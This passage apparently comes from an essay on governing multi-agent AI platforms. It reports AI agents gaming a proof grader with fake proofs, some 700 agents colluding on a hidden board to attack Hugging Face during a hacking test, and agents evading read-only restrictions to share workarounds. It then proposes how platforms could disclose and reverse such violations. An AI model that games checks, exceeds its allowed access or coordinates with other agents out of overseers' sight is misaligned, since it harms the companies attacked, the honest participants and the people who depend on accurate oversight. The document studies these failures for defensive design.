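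The converts' written reasoning fits all three reasons for copying. One agent, prover-mu, was at first afraid of getting zero credit. After seeing other agents' fake proofs accepted, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". According to the prompt, the system would detect every attempt, so a single accepted fake disproved the claim. A few accepted fakes would not have disproved a more modest claim, such as a 75 percent chance of detection.

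Even if agents had believed a warning, it would have deterred them only weakly. An agent that couldn't solve a problem honestly already had zero credit for it, so it would have lost only a little time if its fake was rejected. In the deterrence condition, this makes the fine close to zero, and even certain detection would not make up for so small a fine.

Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the fake proofs, figured out how they worked and saved the trick in their own files. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that agents came to treat the automatic checks as the real rules, ahead of the instructions in their prompts.

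Honest work also became less rewarding as the cheating spread. One agent, prover-nu, tried to compete "with math alone" but switched to cheating after others repeatedly closed problems it was working on. Another, prover-zeta, recorded an "ethical dilemma" and later wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!" An honest agent could lose its last chance to earn any credit, so the pressure to defect was stronger than in the common-pot example, where an agent always gains 7 by defecting, however many others do.

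The whistleblowers used the same open channels. After losing a difficult problem, prover-beta examined the library and found the fraud. It warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. A second agent, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw in a private test, warned everyone on the public board and left the simulation. Others demanded that the organisers cancel the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had used the flaw, proposed ways to fix the grader.

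None of this stopped the cheating. The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address, but the researchers read them only after the run. The agents couldn't delete a fake proof, reopen a problem or punish anyone. According to tbreak, the paper calls this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

The Next Web and tbreak both report that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, so it was not a fluke. But all the agents ran on the same model and competed in the same unusual contest, in which only the quickest agent got credit. The researchers recommend graduated sanctions and giving agents a say in the rules. This is a reasonable inference from what the agents lacked, but no press account of the study mentions a run in which they had such powers. Agents able to delete proofs might also have deleted their rivals' honest ones, as the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's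 simulations suggest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In a more serious incident in July 2026, hardly any agents refused to take part. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research and reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

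Of 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in. Participation had been about 20 percent until one agent demonstrated a working way into the company's systems. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes only one agent that declined entirely, and found none that tried to alert a human.

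Imitation was probably not the main motive. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The classifiers found that 97 wanted information about the program that would score them, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

Agents sometimes heeded one another's objections too, even in a group that was breaking into a company. One agent asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

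The contrast with DeepMind's agents doesn't prove that open channels produce more dissent, because the models and tasks were different. The agents on the hidden board were also not a typical sample. They had found it while looking for ways to cheat, usually because their own tasks were impossible.

### Hiding violations or letting agents look

The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in 1968 that rules survive partly because most violations stay hidden. Both models above partly support this, since an agent that sees no violations never reaches its threshold, and its estimate of the risk stays at 75 percent. In the DeepMind study, 62 agents didn't cheat partly because they didn't know how. If they had learned of the flaw and split in the same proportions as the other 38, about 23 of them would have cheated.

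There would also have been about 39 more whistleblowers. Both figures are illustrative, since the agents that noticed the flaw may have differed from those that didn't. Whether the extra knowledge would have done more harm than good depends on whether whistleblowers can achieve anything. More of them would not have helped in that run, because they couldn't achieve anything there. On a platform that responds to reports within minutes, they might have ended the cheating almost at once.

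Secrecy has other weaknesses. An agent that commits a violation still knows about it, and one that has gone unpunished three times has learned as much about the risk of punishment as an observer would have. Honest agents can't avoid a cheat they don't know about. And if nine hidden violations come to light together, an agent's estimate of the risk of punishment falls from 75 to 23 percent at once, before the platform can show that it responds to violations.

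Cutting off communication may just move it elsewhere. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes the DeepMind paper's argument that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. The paper recommends attractive channels that people can monitor and audit. The Hugging Face incident supports the paper's argument, as does an earlier incident that Import AI describes. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. These cases show only that some agents evade restrictions, not how many would have cheated if they had had an official channel.

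Agents need to know that a violation had consequences, but they rarely need working instructions for repeating it, so a platform can withhold those instructions and publish the rest. Software security has a similar custom. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Agents can copy one another too quickly for a delay alone to be enough, so a platform also needs to be able to suspend the affected action at once.

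Whistleblowers can also spread a cheating method by accident. When prover-rho warned the others on the public board, its message named the trick. A private reporting channel avoids this only if somebody reads the reports, because otherwise an agent that wants to stop the cheating has a good reason to go public.

### What to publish, and when

A platform could release information in stages:

| When | What to publish | What to hold back |
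|---|---|---|
| Within minutes of credible evidence | Which action the platform has suspended, and where to send more evidence | The method, and the accused agent's name unless others need it to protect themselves |
| After the verdict | The agent, the rule it broke, the sanction, and how the platform reversed the gain | The method, if it still works |
| After the repair | How the violation worked | Details that would identify clients or accusers |
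| Every month | Violations found, the share that led to a sanction, the usual delay, and verdicts reversed on appeal | – |

A fast response matters most at the beginning. At the average pace of the DeepMind run, about six fake proofs would get through in five minutes and 34 in 27 minutes. An automatic rule could have paused the addition of new solutions to the library as soon as, say, three agents reported the same flaw. Rivals could abuse such a rule by filing false reports together, but a short pause does much less damage than removing an innocent agent.

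The platform should also reverse the gain from the violation. In the DeepMind contest, this would have meant deleting the fake proofs, cancelling the credit for them and reopening the problems. Honest agents would then have had a reason to keep working. For the clinics, it would mean releasing the extra slots and offering them to the patients who have waited longest. A fine alone would leave those patients no better off, and their agents would still have lost by following the rule.

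An announcement can encourage defection if it stresses how common defection is. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested signs in the Petrified Forest in Arizona, where visitors take fossil wood. Visitors stole about 8 percent of the marked pieces the researchers had laid out when a sign stressed how many people had taken wood, and less than 2 percent when it simply asked them not to take any. "Hoarding is a growing problem" would be a poor announcement for the same reason. The clinics could instead report that 40 of last month's 5,000 bookings were duplicates, that they cancelled all 40, and that they capped the two agents responsible at one slot per patient.

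Such figures help only if enforcement is reasonably good. If a platform truthfully reports that it punished two of ten defections, an agent that initially estimated the risk of punishment at 75 percent now estimates it at 5/14, or 36 percent. A fine of 14 no longer deters it from defecting for a gain of 7, and the fine would have to be at least 20. The platform may be tempted to hide its failures or to announce fines it never collected. An outside auditor who can compare the announcements with the payments would make both harder.

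Serious incidents need a longer account. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation should establish, among other things, which models were involved and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents tried to deceive people. It should also look for the cause in the models' training and check whether the planned remedy addresses that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner. OpenAI has said it is working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents, according to Import AI.

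When no platform has power over the offender, the verdict has to reach the agents that can refuse to deal with it. A marketplace could send its signed verdict to other marketplaces, and each could report back whether it has restricted the agent. If none of them does, everyone who reads the verdict learns that the agent was guilty and kept its business, which shows them that defection can go unpunished. The marketplaces should therefore agree in advance on at least a small response, such as requiring a deposit from any agent with a recent verdict against it. Even when they have no sanction to announce, they should warn clients whom the agent could harm.
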